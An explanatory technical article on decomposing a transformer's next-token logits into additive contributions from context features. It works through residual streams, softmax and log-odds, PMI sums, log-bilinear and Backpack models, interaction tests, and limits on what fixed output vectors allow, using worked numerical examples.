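# Decomposing a language model's next-token logits into contributions from the context

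## How a language model turns a context into logits

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, given the text so far, called the context. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Before computing the probabilities, the model computes a positive or negative number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Decomposing a logit means writing it as a sum in which each word or other feature of the context contributes one term. For example, the sum might show how much of the logit for "swim" came from the word "fish" earlier in the sentence.

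The last step of the computation makes such sums possible. Most current models share that step because they are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models.

### From tokens to the final state

Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* runs the phrase "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her" through the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The phrase splits into ten tokens, each an entry in a vocabulary of 50,257. The embedding matrix is a table with one learned vector of 768 numbers for each entry. The model looks up each token's vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The layers work only with the resulting vectors, one per position, and have to change the one at " her" until it leads to a sensible continuation, such as " sister".

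Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) bases its analysis of small transformers on this fact. A layer can remove something from the stream only by adding its negative, and the paper reports hints that some parts of trained models do this.

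The layers are of two kinds, and they alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head does the following at a position i:

1. It computes a "query" vector from the stream at i, and a "key" vector from the stream at every position j up to and including i.
2. It takes the inner product of the query with each key, scales the results, and turns them into positive attention weights A_ij. In most models these sum to one.
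3. It multiplies the stream vector x_j at each position by a learned matrix W_OV, scales the product by A_ij, and adds up over positions.

So the output of a head at position i is

Σ_j A_ij · (x_j W_OV)

The matrix W_OV is the same for every input, but the model recomputes the attention weights for each context. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents attention in this form, which is convenient here because a head's output is already a weighted sum over positions in the context.

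A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function to get the neuron activations. Its output is Σ_k n_k · w_k, where n_k is the activation of neuron k and w_k is that neuron's learned vector. This too is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, in which the weights n_k depend nonlinearly on the stream vector.

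GPT-2's smallest version has twelve of these pairs of layers. For a more recent model, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes: the larger of its two models has 36 layers, 64 heads in each, a residual stream of 2,880 numbers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Some details differ from the outline above. A gpt-oss head has an extra learned term in the denominator of its attention weights, so that the weights on the tokens can sum to less than one, and each feed-forward layer consists of 128 smaller networks, of which a router selects four for each token. None of this disturbs the additive pattern. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) writes the update for a current model in two lines, which in plain notation are

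x_mid = x + Attention(LN(x))

x_next = x_mid + FeedForward(LN(x_mid))

LN stands for normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before a layer uses it. The gpt-oss models divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries. GPT-2 uses an older variant, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset. One more normalisation follows the last layer. The output of this normalisation at the last position of the context is the final state, h, which is the only information about the context that the output step receives.

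### Output vectors, logits and softmax

The model holds one further vector for every token in the vocabulary. These are the output vectors, and together they form the unembedding matrix. Any vocabulary token can be a candidate for the next position. The logit of a candidate v is the inner product of the final state with that candidate's output vector u_v:

logit(v) = h · u_v

The inner product is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Some models also add a constant for each token, but GPT-2 does not. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes the inner product as a measure of how compatible a token is with a context. After "Papa eats caviar with a", a good model's learned vectors should score "spoon" higher than "fork", and "fork" higher than "pencil".

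GPT-2 uses the same vectors for its embeddings and its outputs. A Calvin University demo compares the two tables and shows that they are identical in every entry. It also shows that if one skips all the layers and takes inner products with the embedding of " her", the highest scores go to " her", " hers" and " herself". Without its layers, the model would mostly repeat the last token. The gpt-oss models seem to keep two separate tables, since OpenAI counts 1.16 billion parameters for embedding and unembedding together, and one table of 201,088 by 2,880 has only about 0.58 billion.

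Logits can be negative and do not sum to anything in particular, so they cannot serve as probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

p(v) = exp(logit(v)) / Σ_w exp(logit(w))

The softmax denominator sums over the whole vocabulary. Softmax keeps the candidate tokens in the same order as their logits and gives each a probability above zero. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the full calculation from the last layer to the probabilities as Softmax(LN(h_L) W_U), where h_L is the residual stream after the last layer and W_U is the unembedding matrix.

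The logits are linear in the model's final state, but the probabilities are not. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by a sum over all candidates, so each candidate's probability depends on every other candidate's logit. For this reason, the sums in this literature are sums of logits. The widely cited blog post *interpreting GPT* is slightly imprecise when it describes GPT-2's probabilistic predictions as a linear function of the activations in its final layer.

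### The general form of the sum

Suppose one can write the final state as a weighted sum of vectors plus a remainder c:

h = c + Σ_f a_f · d_f

Each f is a context feature, meaning anything in the context that gets a term of its own. It may be a token, or a direction in the vector space that some method has picked out. The vector d_f belongs to the feature, and the number a_f is its weight in this context, which in a real model generally depends on all the other words too. Now take the inner product of both sides with u_v. An inner product distributes over a sum and lets a constant factor pass outside. That is one of the axioms by which Cotterell and colleagues define it, and it gives

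logit(v) = b_v + Σ_f a_f · (d_f · u_v)

The baseline b_v is c · u_v plus the token's output constant, if the model has one. The rest of the logit is the sum of the features' contributions, where feature f adds a_f · (d_f · u_v) to the logit of candidate v. A contribution is large when the feature has a large weight and its vector matches the candidate's output vector. It is zero when the two vectors are at right angles, whatever the feature's weight, and negative when they point in opposing directions.

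The derivation takes one line of algebra and uses no facts about language or training. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces the corresponding step for a transformer with "By linearity". The hard part is writing h as a sum of meaningful terms.

The decomposition is easy for a transformer with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues consider. This model looks up the embedding of the current token and takes its inner product with each output vector to get the logits. Each logit is therefore a sum over a single feature, the current token, with weight 1. At best, this model approximates how often each token follows another, so "Barack" raises the logit of "Obama".

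### A worked example: fish and bird

This example uses a vocabulary of three candidate tokens and vectors of two numbers. The figures are invented, and a real model's vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

The output vectors are swim (2, 0), float (1.8, 0.4) and fly (0, 2). The context has two features: fish, with vector (1, 0) and weight 0.75, and bird, with vector (0, 1) and weight 0.25. There is no baseline. The final state is therefore

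h = 0.75 · (1, 0) + 0.25 · (0, 1) = (0.75, 0.25)

The inner product of fish with the output vector for "float" is 1.8, and fish has a weight of 0.75, so it contributes 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35 to the logit for "float". Bird has an inner product of 0.4 and a weight of 0.25, so it contributes 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The same calculation gives the contributions for the other candidates.

| Candidate | Contribution of fish | Contribution of bird | Logit | Probability |
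|---|---|---|---|---|
| swim | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.43 |
| float | 1.35 | 0.10 | 1.45 | 0.41 |
| fly | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

"Swim" comes out on top, though "float" is the better match by the measure of similarity that most people would reach for. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count:

cos(h, u_v) = (h · u_v) / (‖h‖ ‖u_v‖)

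The cosine of the final state with "swim" is about 0.95, with "float" about 0.99 and with "fly" about 0.32. The final state points almost exactly along "float", but "swim" gets the higher logit only because its output vector is longer, 2 against roughly 1.84. The same can happen in trained models. Calvin University points out that GPT-2's vectors differ in length, so a token can get the largest inner product through its magnitude alone. Because a logit depends on both direction and length, "similarity" in a decomposition of logits has to mean the inner product. If it meant the cosine, the terms would no longer add up to the logit.

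### Four questions to ask of any decomposition

The algebra allows many different sums, so we can learn little about a model from the formula alone. How informative a particular sum is depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **What are the features?** The logits do not settle this. Replace bird in the example with a feature "animal", with vector (1, 1) and weight 0.25, and lower the weight of fish to 0.5. The final state is still (0.75, 0.25) and every logit stays as it was, but the contribution of fish to "swim" has dropped from 1.5 to 1.0. Some outside reason has to favour one set of features over another.

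2. **What sets their weights?** They may be attention weights, neuron activations, or coefficients that a separate method fits afterwards. It also pays to check the lengths of the vectors. Fish with vector (2, 0) and weight 0.375 makes exactly the same contributions as before, so a weight on its own is not a measure of importance.

3. **What is the similarity measured between?** The formula compares the candidate's output vector with d_f, the feature's vector in the form in which it reaches the output. When the feature is a word, this need not be the word's embedding, because attention heads multiply vectors by W_OV on the way. So a large inner product between fish and "swim" in the formula does not imply that the two words have similar embeddings.

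4. **Is the sum exact?** The awkward part is the final normalisation, which divides by a scale computed from the whole vector, so that no piece of the residual stream has a normalised value of its own. The usual remedy is to run the model, record the scale and treat it as a constant. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words that the prompt forbids, does this and gets contributions that add up to the forbidden word's actual logit. *CoRect* (2026), which treats the normalisation as locally linear, calls the resulting split an approximation. Both descriptions can be right. With the recorded scale, the total is exact for the context that the model has just processed. Change a word and the scale changes too, so the old terms describe the new context only approximately. The scale is an example of a frozen quantity: a value that depends on the input, but that the analyst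 holds at its observed level to make the rest of the computation linear.

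## What it means to add contributions in logit space

In the fish and bird example, fish adds 1.50 to the logit of "swim". How much this changes the probability of "swim" depends on how likely "swim" was to begin with and on what fish adds to the logits of the other candidates.

### One logit multiplies the odds by 2.72

The odds of a candidate are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.50 means odds of 1, and a probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Softmax gives each candidate a share proportional to the exponential of its logit, so the odds of v are

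p(v) / (1 − p(v)) = exp(logit(v)) / Σ_{w≠v} exp(logit(w))

Adding δ to the logit of v, with the other logits fixed, multiplies the numerator of v's odds by exp(δ) and leaves the denominator unchanged. This multiplies the odds by exp(δ), whatever they were before. For δ = 1, the factor is about 2.72.

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after one extra logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
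| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 24.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 269 | 0.996 |

The same contribution can therefore move a probability by 23 percentage points or by less than two, so contributions shouldn't be read as shares of a probability. Adding to a token's logit multiplies its odds, so a feature that contributes 1 and another that contributes 2 together multiply the odds by about 20. Most candidates in a vocabulary of 50,000 or more start out very unlikely and need large contributions to become likely. A token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 needs about 11.5 extra logits to reach 0.50.

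### Only differences between candidates count

The calculation above changed one logit and kept the rest fixed. Real context features rarely change only one logit, because a feature's vector has some inner product with every output vector.

Take the extreme case, in which a feature adds the same constant c to all logits. Every exponential in the softmax then grows by the factor exp(c), above and below the line, and the factor cancels. The probabilities stay exactly as they were. It follows that the absolute size of a logit means nothing, and neither does the absolute size of a contribution. The log-odds between two candidates do have a meaning, since the constant drops out of the difference:

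logit(v) − logit(w) = log(p(v) / p(w)) = (b_v − b_w) + Σ_f a_f · (d_f · (u_v − u_w))

In the example, fish contributes 1.50 to "swim" and 1.35 to "float". These are the two largest numbers in the table, but together they raise the log-odds of "swim" over "float" by only 0.15. Bird lowers the log-odds by 0.10, leaving 0.05, so the two words have similar probabilities, 0.43 and 0.41.

When there is no obvious alternative to compare with, the usual fix is to centre each feature's contributions by subtracting their average over all candidates. The contributions of fish average 0.95, so after centring they are 0.55 to "swim", 0.40 to "float" and −0.95 to "fly". Those of bird become −0.20, −0.10 and 0.30. Centring changes no probabilities or log-odds, but it shows that bird counts against "swim" by raising the alternatives, which was hidden when its contribution to "swim" was zero.

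Centring amounts to subtracting the mean output vector from every output vector, so an analyst can do it once for a whole model. The plain average is only a convention, and it gives a token that almost never occurs the same weight as "the". If the average is weighted by the model's probabilities instead, the centred contribution measures how fast the log-probability of v would rise if one scaled the feature up slightly.

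### When word associations add exactly

Suppose we skip the neural network and count words in a large body of text. For each context word a and candidate v, the counts give the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(v; a) = log( p(v | a) / p(v) )

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a context word a and a token v is positive when a makes v more likely and negative when a makes v less likely. Could we get the logit of v by adding up its PMI with each context word?

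Bayes' rule gives the answer. For two context words a and b,

p(v | a, b) = p(v) · p(a, b | v) / p(a, b)

If a and b are independent given the next word, then p(a, b | v) = p(a | v) · p(b | v). Each of these factors equals the word's overall frequency times the exponential of its PMI with v, for instance p(a | v) = p(a) · exp(PMI(v; a)). Taking logarithms,

log p(v | a, b) = log p(v) + PMI(v; a) + PMI(v; b) + constant

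The constant contains only a and b, so it is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the next-token probabilities. The rest is a baseline for how common v is plus a sum of pairwise associations. The same argument holds with more context words.

The derivation depends on the independence condition, which requires that among all the contexts that precede "swim", those containing "fish" contain "lake" at the same rate as the others. "Fish" and "lake" can still be associated in the language as a whole, as long as the choice of next word accounts for it. The sum also holds under a weaker condition. The derivation drops the term log[p(a, b | v) / (p(a | v) · p(b | v))], which measures how strongly a and b are associated before v. If this term is the same for every candidate v, it adds the same constant to every logit.

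Ordinary text often breaks the condition. For example, suppose that "hocus" or "pocus" alone multiplies the odds of "magic" by 10, which is 2.30 logits. The words come as a pair, so the second adds no information once the first is there. The correct factor for the pair is still 10, but adding the two associations counts the same evidence twice and gives 4.60 logits, a factor of 100. If "magic" started at a probability of 0.01, its probability should rise to about 0.09, but the sum raises it to 0.50.

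Instead of using the raw associations, a trained model could give each word 1.15 logits, which would work if the two words always appeared together. If each also appears alone, no fixed pair of contributions works, because each word must contribute 2.30 logits when it appears alone, and the two must add up to 2.30 when they appear together.

### A split that needs no independence

There is a way to write the log-probability as a sum of associations that is exact for any text whatever. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, derive it from the chain rule of probability. Start with the probability of the next token x_t given no context, and let in the preceding tokens one at a time, the nearest first. Each new token changes the log-probability by its conditional PMI with x_t, meaning the PMI computed only among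 texts that share the nearer tokens:

log p(x_t | last k tokens) − log p(x_t | last k−1 tokens) = PMI(x_t; x_{t−k} | x_{t−k+1}, …, x_{t−1})

Add these up over all k and the intermediate terms cancel:

log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) = log p(x_t) + Σ_k PMI(x_t; x_{t−k} | x_{t−k+1}, …, x_{t−1})

The first term on the right is the unigram term, the log of the token's overall frequency. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the log of the softmax denominator, which is the same for all candidates, so this split also applies to the logits, up to that shared constant.

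The formula handles "hocus pocus" correctly, giving 2.30 to "pocus" and nothing to "hocus" given "pocus". But if the farther word is added first, "hocus" gets all 2.30 instead. Wang and colleagues call the split unique, which is true once the order is fixed as near to far. A more serious problem is that the terms are no longer associations between two words. The term for the tenth token back also depends on the nine tokens in between. No corpus is large enough to supply counts for most sequences of that length, so estimating the terms is as hard as language modelling itself.

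Wang and colleagues tested which of the split's early terms they could find inside a trained model. They used two models from Pythia, an open family of transformers, with about 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, which are regressions on the residual stream, to predict statistics of a token and the one or two before it, counted in a corpus of Wikipedia articles. They scored the probes on token combinations held out from training, using R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts. The values below come from the best layer at the end of training, which was always one of layers 3 to 6.

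| Quantity | R², Pythia-410M | R², Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the token alone | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| Log-probability given one preceding token | 0.835 | 0.824 |
| PMI with that preceding token | 0.644 | 0.625 |
| Log-probability given two preceding tokens | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| Conditional PMI with the second token back | 0.157 | 0.179 |

The log-probability given two tokens can be recovered with an R² of about 0.76. Most of that seems to come from the simpler terms inside it, since the one new term it adds is barely recoverable. Noisy targets may explain part of the drop, because the counts were unsmoothed and rare triples give unreliable estimates. Still, a high R² for the total doesn't show that each of its terms is well predicted.

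The probes also don't show that Pythia gets its logits by adding these terms. A probe measures what can be decoded from the residual stream, but the model may do something else with that information. In the study, for example, the larger model's output came closest to plain word frequencies at training step 128 of 143,000 and then moved away from them, yet the unigram term stayed just as easy to decode.

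### Log-bilinear models: one fixed term for each word and position

Mnih and Hinton (2007), in *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling*, built a language model whose logits are additive by design. Every word w has a learned vector r_w, and every position i in the context has a learned matrix C_i. With w_i for the word at position i, the logit is

logit(v) = b_v + Σ_i (r_{w_i} C_i) · r_v

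Here b_v stands for the bias terms, which do not depend on the context. The name "log-bilinear" comes from the inner product, which is linear in the context word's vector with the candidate's vector fixed, and vice versa.

In the general formula, the context features are the words in their positions, each with a weight of 1 and the vector r_{w_i} C_i. A word's contribution to a given logit depends only on the word and its position, so "fish" three places back adds the same amount to the logit of "swim" in every sentence. Unlike in the sum of PMIs, training fits all the terms together, so it can shrink the contributions of words that tend to provide the same evidence. This can correct for double counting on average, but not in each individual context.

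The original model used the same vectors for context words and candidates. *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Training Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2012) gives the version with a separate table of vectors for each.

The standard measure of a language model's predictions is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next word. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 100 means the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing among 100 equally likely words. Mnih and Hinton trained models on 14 million words of Associated Press news. With ten words of context, the log-bilinear model reached 107.8, and the best n-gram model, which estimates probabilities from counts of short word sequences, reached 123.2. Going from five words of context to ten improved the log-bilinear model by 8%, while the n-gram models did not improve with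 longer contexts. This makes sense, because long sequences seldom repeat exactly, but an additive model can learn about each position separately.

Averaging the ten-word model's predictions with those of an n-gram model lowered the perplexity to 92.1, so the n-gram model had learned something the ten-word model had not. One plausible source of the gain is that an n-gram table stores whole word combinations, which a sum over single words has to leave out.

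Theorists still use the model as a starting point. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) add a second inner product to represent what a text is about, using a function that varies between documents. They then prove how fast a transformer can learn from text generated this way. Their model adds the two inner products, but each may combine the words nonlinearly. They do not intend the model for generating text.

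### The interaction test

What a sum over single words leaves out has a precise measure. Pick two candidates and write L for the log-odds between them. Pick two places in the context, with words A or A′ in one and B or B′ in the other, and run the model on all four combinations. The interaction is

L(A, B) − L(A′, B) − L(A, B′) + L(A′, B′)

If each word has a fixed contribution, then L(A, B) = β + g(A) + h(B), where β is the contribution from the rest of the context. Substituting this into the interaction formula cancels every term, so the interaction is exactly zero for any choice of words. A log-bilinear model therefore cannot produce an interaction, no matter how many dimensions its vectors have or how long it is trained.

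Negation needs one. Let L be the log-odds of "happy" over "sad" as the next word, with these invented but reasonable values:

| Phrase in the context | Log-odds of "happy" over "sad" |
|---|---|
| good | +2 |
| not good | −2 |
| bad | −2 |
| not bad | +2 |

A is a neutral word that replaces "not", so the other words keep their positions, and A′ is "not". B is "good" and B′ is "bad". The interaction is 2 − (−2) − (−2) + 2 = 8.

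An additive model must give "not" a single contribution, but that contribution would have to be −4 to turn "good" into "not good" and +4 to turn "bad" into "not bad". The least-squares compromise is zero, and by symmetry "good" and "bad" get zero as well, so the model predicts even odds for all four phrases. Whatever contributions the model uses, the sizes of its four errors must add up to at least 8 logits, the size of the interaction. At least one phrase is therefore off by 2 logits or more, which is a factor of at least 7.4 in the odds.

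"Hocus" and "pocus" also have a nonzero interaction, but with the opposite sign. Each word alone adds 2.30 to the logit, and both together also add 2.30, so the interaction is 2.30 − 2.30 − 2.30 + 0 = −2.30. In both redundancy and negation, the effect of one word depends on another.

The test uses log-odds because probabilities would show interactions even in a purely additive model. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 by 23 percentage points, but a probability of 0.01 by less than two. The logit of a single candidate is also unsuitable, because adding a different constant to all logits in each of the four contexts could create or remove an interaction without changing any prediction.

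The result also depends on what counts as a feature. If "not good" has its own term, the sum fits perfectly. N-gram tables handle negation this way, but the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with their length. Alternatively, single words can remain the features, with weights that depend on the context. The same four-way test can be run on a large transformer, where the words' weights do depend on context.

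### Backpack models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, designed a model that does this while keeping the vectors themselves fixed. Each vocabulary token x has k sense vectors C(x)_1 to C(x)_k, usually 16 of them, which are the same in every context. The final state at position i is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all tokens so far, and the logits follow by linearity:

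h_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_{ℓij} · C(x_j)_ℓ

logit(v) = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_{ℓij} · (C(x_j)_ℓ · u_v)

In a backpack model, a transformer reads the whole context and computes the weights α, which are never negative and, for each sense, sum to one over the positions. The model has no final normalisation to freeze, so the contributions sum exactly to the logits.

Sun and Hewitt (2023) explain in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* that a sense's scores over the vocabulary depend only on the word, and that the context determines only how important those scores are. An analyst can therefore list the tokens that a sense vector promotes and know that the list holds in every context. In the English model, sense 3 mostly promotes likely next tokens, such as "rate" after "interest", and sense 12 promotes related words, such as "delicious" for "tasty". Hewitt and colleagues note that these are not dictionary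 senses.

The model can now handle negation. Suppose "good" has one sense that favours "happy" over "sad" by 4 and another that favours "sad" by 4. In a neutral sentence the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the log-odds of "happy" over "sad" are 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = +2. After "not", the weights swap and the log-odds are −2. If the senses of "bad" have the opposite signs, the model favours the right word after all four phrases, and the interaction is 8. The terms in the interaction test no longer cancel because "good" doesn't make the same contribution g in both versions of the context.

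Even with context-dependent weights, the model is limited by its fixed sense vectors and output vectors. For example, two candidates with the same output vector would get the same logit in every context. Hewitt and colleagues answer the worry about negation much as above, saying that the weights can handle it if the preceding text contains the right building blocks. They say they do not know whether a Backpack can express everything that a transformer can.

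With only one vector per word, the model often lacks the vectors it needs to form the right sum. A non-negative weight can reduce the contribution of "good" to zero but cannot reverse it. This may partly explain why the number of senses matters so much. With shortened training, perplexity was 38.6 with one sense per word, 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64.

The full-size Backpack has 170 million parameters, of which 124 million are in the transformer that computes the weights. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on about 50 billion tokens of web text and compared it with an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters. Perplexity was 20.1 for the Backpack and 20.2 for the transformer. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, the Backpack got 37.5% right and the transformer 34.9%. On BLiMP, which tests grammar with pairs of sentences, the Backpack scored 76.3%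 and the transformer 81.9%. Sun and Hewitt found that the two kinds of model also performed similarly in Chinese, with perplexities of 9.18 for the Backpack and 8.87 for the transformer, though the Backpack again had extra parameters for its senses.

### What context-dependent weights cost

In the "not good" example, the sum assigns −2 to "good" and zero to "not", because "not" has no sense that bears on "happy" or "sad". Every term is correct and the total is exact, but removing "not" changes the log-odds from −2 to +2. "Not" affects the result only through the weights, which are computed by a transformer with 124 million parameters. The decomposition gives these weights but doesn't explain how the transformer arrived at them.

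With fixed weights, we could use a word's contribution to predict what would happen if we replaced the word. In a Backpack, this works only if the replacement leaves the weights unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their model with generalised additive models, a classical family in which each input has its own function and the results are summed. A Backpack is not a generalised additive model because its weights depend on all the inputs. Hewitt and colleagues expect that a model without such weights would be too weak for language.

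This still leaves a class of changes whose effects one can predict exactly, namely changes to the sense vectors themselves. The weights come from the transformer, which never receives the sense vectors as input, so editing a sense leaves the weights alone. Hewitt and colleagues used this in several ways:

- **Gender bias.** They noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns, such as "nurse" and "CEO", promotes a stereotyped pronoun. They measured bias as the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she", larger over smaller, averaged over prompts, so that 1 is unbiased. Deleting sense 10 of the profession word took the ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and tuning how much to remove for each profession took it to 2.16. In the ordinary transformer, deleting a "he minus she" direction from the word's embedding took the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72.
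- **Topic.** They scaled up senses that promote words from a chosen topic. This steered the generated text at least as well as a slower method based on gradients, though an unmodified transformer scored higher on overall text quality.
- **Facts.** In the senses of "MacBook" they replaced the part that predicts "Apple" with one that predicts "HP", and the model went on to write about HP's MacBook. For this they offer only sample texts.

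The bias experiment used simple prompts with one profession each, so it shows that the intervention works but provides little evidence about bias in general use.

Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, tested directly whether the contributions are exact. At 300 positions, they took the ten largest contributions to the correct token's logit and deleted the corresponding sense at its position, one at a time. The change in the logit matched the contribution to numerical precision, as the algebra guarantees. In a control where they passed the sum through a small nonlinear network before the output, the contributions were typically wrong by 43 to 48%.

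The same study allows negative weights. Its model computes two sets of attention weights for each sense and subtracts a multiple of one from the other, so context can make a sense count against a candidate token. In a financial sentence, the weight of the "river" sense of "bank" fell from −0.10 to −0.50, but Skianis and colleagues found that this example is not typical. Removing the negative weights from the trained model raised perplexity from 23.5 to 350, and the increase was, if anything, slightly smaller after words with many meanings. Signed weights also make a sense harder to read, because the tokens it normally promotes are suppressed whenever its weight is negative.

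Their comparison is a harder test of the architecture than the original comparison, because both models get about 70 million parameters. The transformer reached a perplexity of 21.09, the standard Backpack 24.60 and the signed version 23.52. Most of the remaining gap arises because the sense vectors use up parameters, which leaves the Backpack's transformer with 8 layers where the plain one has 14. A plain transformer with 8 layers reached 23.38, hardly better than the signed Backpack. Putting the nonlinear network after the sum improved perplexity by only 0.43. So a sum over fixed vectors loses little accuracy at this size, provided that a strong network sets the weights. The advantage of signed weights shrank from 4.4% to 2.5% as the models grew to 350 million parameters, and nobody has shown what happens at the scale of current systems.

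Other recent work tries to extend the sense interface to more languages and models. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) adapts a Backpack to new languages by aligning the sense mixtures of translated sentences. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) starts from an ordinary pretrained transformer. Converting it into a Backpack raised its perplexity by a factor of 9.5. The method that worked adds a weighted sum of sense vectors to the model's final state and leaves the original computation in place. The model keeps its accuracy, but the sense vectors account for only the added part of each logit.

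## What similarity between output vectors forces on the logits

A Backpack restricts what a word can contribute by keeping its sense vectors fixed. An ordinary transformer doesn't have this restriction because its layers can build a new final state for every context. But its output vectors are fixed after training, and every contribution to a logit is computed using them. If the output vectors of two candidates are related, their logits are therefore related in every context.

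### Nearby output vectors

Take a context feature with vector d, its weight included, and two candidates a and b. The feature's contributions to them differ by d · (u_a − u_b). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|d · u_a − d · u_b| ≤ ‖d‖ ‖u_a − u_b‖

A feature that adds a lot to one token's logit must add nearly as much to the logit of any other token whose output vector is close enough to the first token's. In the earlier example, the output vectors of "swim" and "float" were (2, 0) and (1.8, 0.4), which are 0.447 apart.

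| | Difference between "swim" and "float" | Largest difference the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Bird | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| Final state | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Bird comes close to the limit because its vector is nearly parallel to the line between the two output vectors. To favour "swim" over "float" by one logit, the final state would need a length of at least 2.24, almost three times its present length. In a real model, the last normalisation sets the scale of the final state, so its length can't increase freely.

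The bound uses the distance between output vectors because cosine ignores their length. If two tokens have nearby output vectors, a feature must add similar amounts to their logits, but it can also do so when the vectors are far apart. For example, "swim" and "fly" have output vectors at right angles, yet a feature with vector (1, 1) adds 2 to both logits.

### King, woman, queen and man

Word vectors often form rough parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "king" is the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". Suppose the output vectors do this exactly, so that u_king − u_man = u_queen − u_woman. Rearranging and taking inner products with the final state gives

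logit(king) + logit(woman) = logit(queen) + logit(man)

This equality between the sums of logits holds in every context, so if "king" and "woman" both score above some level, "queen" and "man" cannot both score below it. Softmax turns the sums into products, so p(king) · p(woman) = p(queen) · p(man). If "king" and "woman" each have probability p, the other two must average at least p. The four probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so p is at most 0.25.

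*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a sentence in which a jester decides between a king and a woman. Both words are good continuations, but according to the paper, GPT-2 cannot give both of them higher logits than "queen" and "man". The example comes from Chang and McCallum, who extended the argument to other groups of words whose output vectors lie in a small subspace.

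*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that two differences between output vectors are parallel, in the part of the space that affects predictions, if and only if the matching log-odds are proportional in every context. If the vectors for "king", "man", "queen" and "woman" form an exact parallelogram, the factor is 1, so the log-odds of "king" over "man" must always equal those of "queen" over "woman". But in the jester's sentence, the first should be high and the second low.

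Trained vectors form parallelograms only approximately. If the sums of opposite corners differ by a small vector e, the corresponding sums of logits can differ by up to ‖h‖ ‖e‖, which gives the model some room to predict the right words. To measure how much the limit hurts predictions, Chang and colleagues continued training GPT-2 with several final states instead of one, for example one that scores words already in the context and another for the rest. "King" and "woman" then no longer share a final state with "queen" and "man". In the smallest GPT-2, perplexity on web text fell about 3%, from 18.96 to 18.43, though feeding more of the model's internal state into the output step was enough to lower it to 18.74. In the next size up, the full method lowered perplexity about 2%, from 15.81 to 15.53. Chang and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 had not fully escaped the problem, despite its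 size.

### Tokens that can never come first

The convex hull of a set of vectors is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Every point in it is a weighted average of the vectors, with weights λ_i that are not negative and sum to one. Suppose the output vector of token x lies in the hull of the others, so that u_x = Σ_i λ_i u_i. Then

h · u_x = Σ_i λ_i (h · u_i)

If the model adds no constants to its logits, the logit of x is a weighted average of other tokens' logits, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For any final state, some other token is therefore at least as likely as x, and the probability of x never exceeds 0.5.

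For example, we can add the candidate "glide" to the vocabulary with the output vector (0.9, 1.2), halfway between those of "float" and "fly". Even if we try to favour "glide" by making the final state equal to its output vector, "fly" scores 2.40 and "glide" scores 2.25.

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved this result in *Stolen Probability* and looked for such words in six small recurrent language models with vectors of 50 to 200 numbers. An exact search was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate method, which flagged between 2,009 and 6,155 words per model. Because they set the method's threshold for each model so that it would flag at least 1,000 words, these counts don't measure how common the problem is.

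The probabilities the model gave the flagged words are better evidence. For each word, Demeter and colleagues took the highest probability the model gave it on the training text, then averaged the 500 highest of these values in each group.

| Model | Vector width | Flagged words | Random words | Unflagged words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax | 50 | 0.004% | 8.1% | 44.3% |
| Single softmax | 200 | 0.113% | 43.3% | 99.0% |
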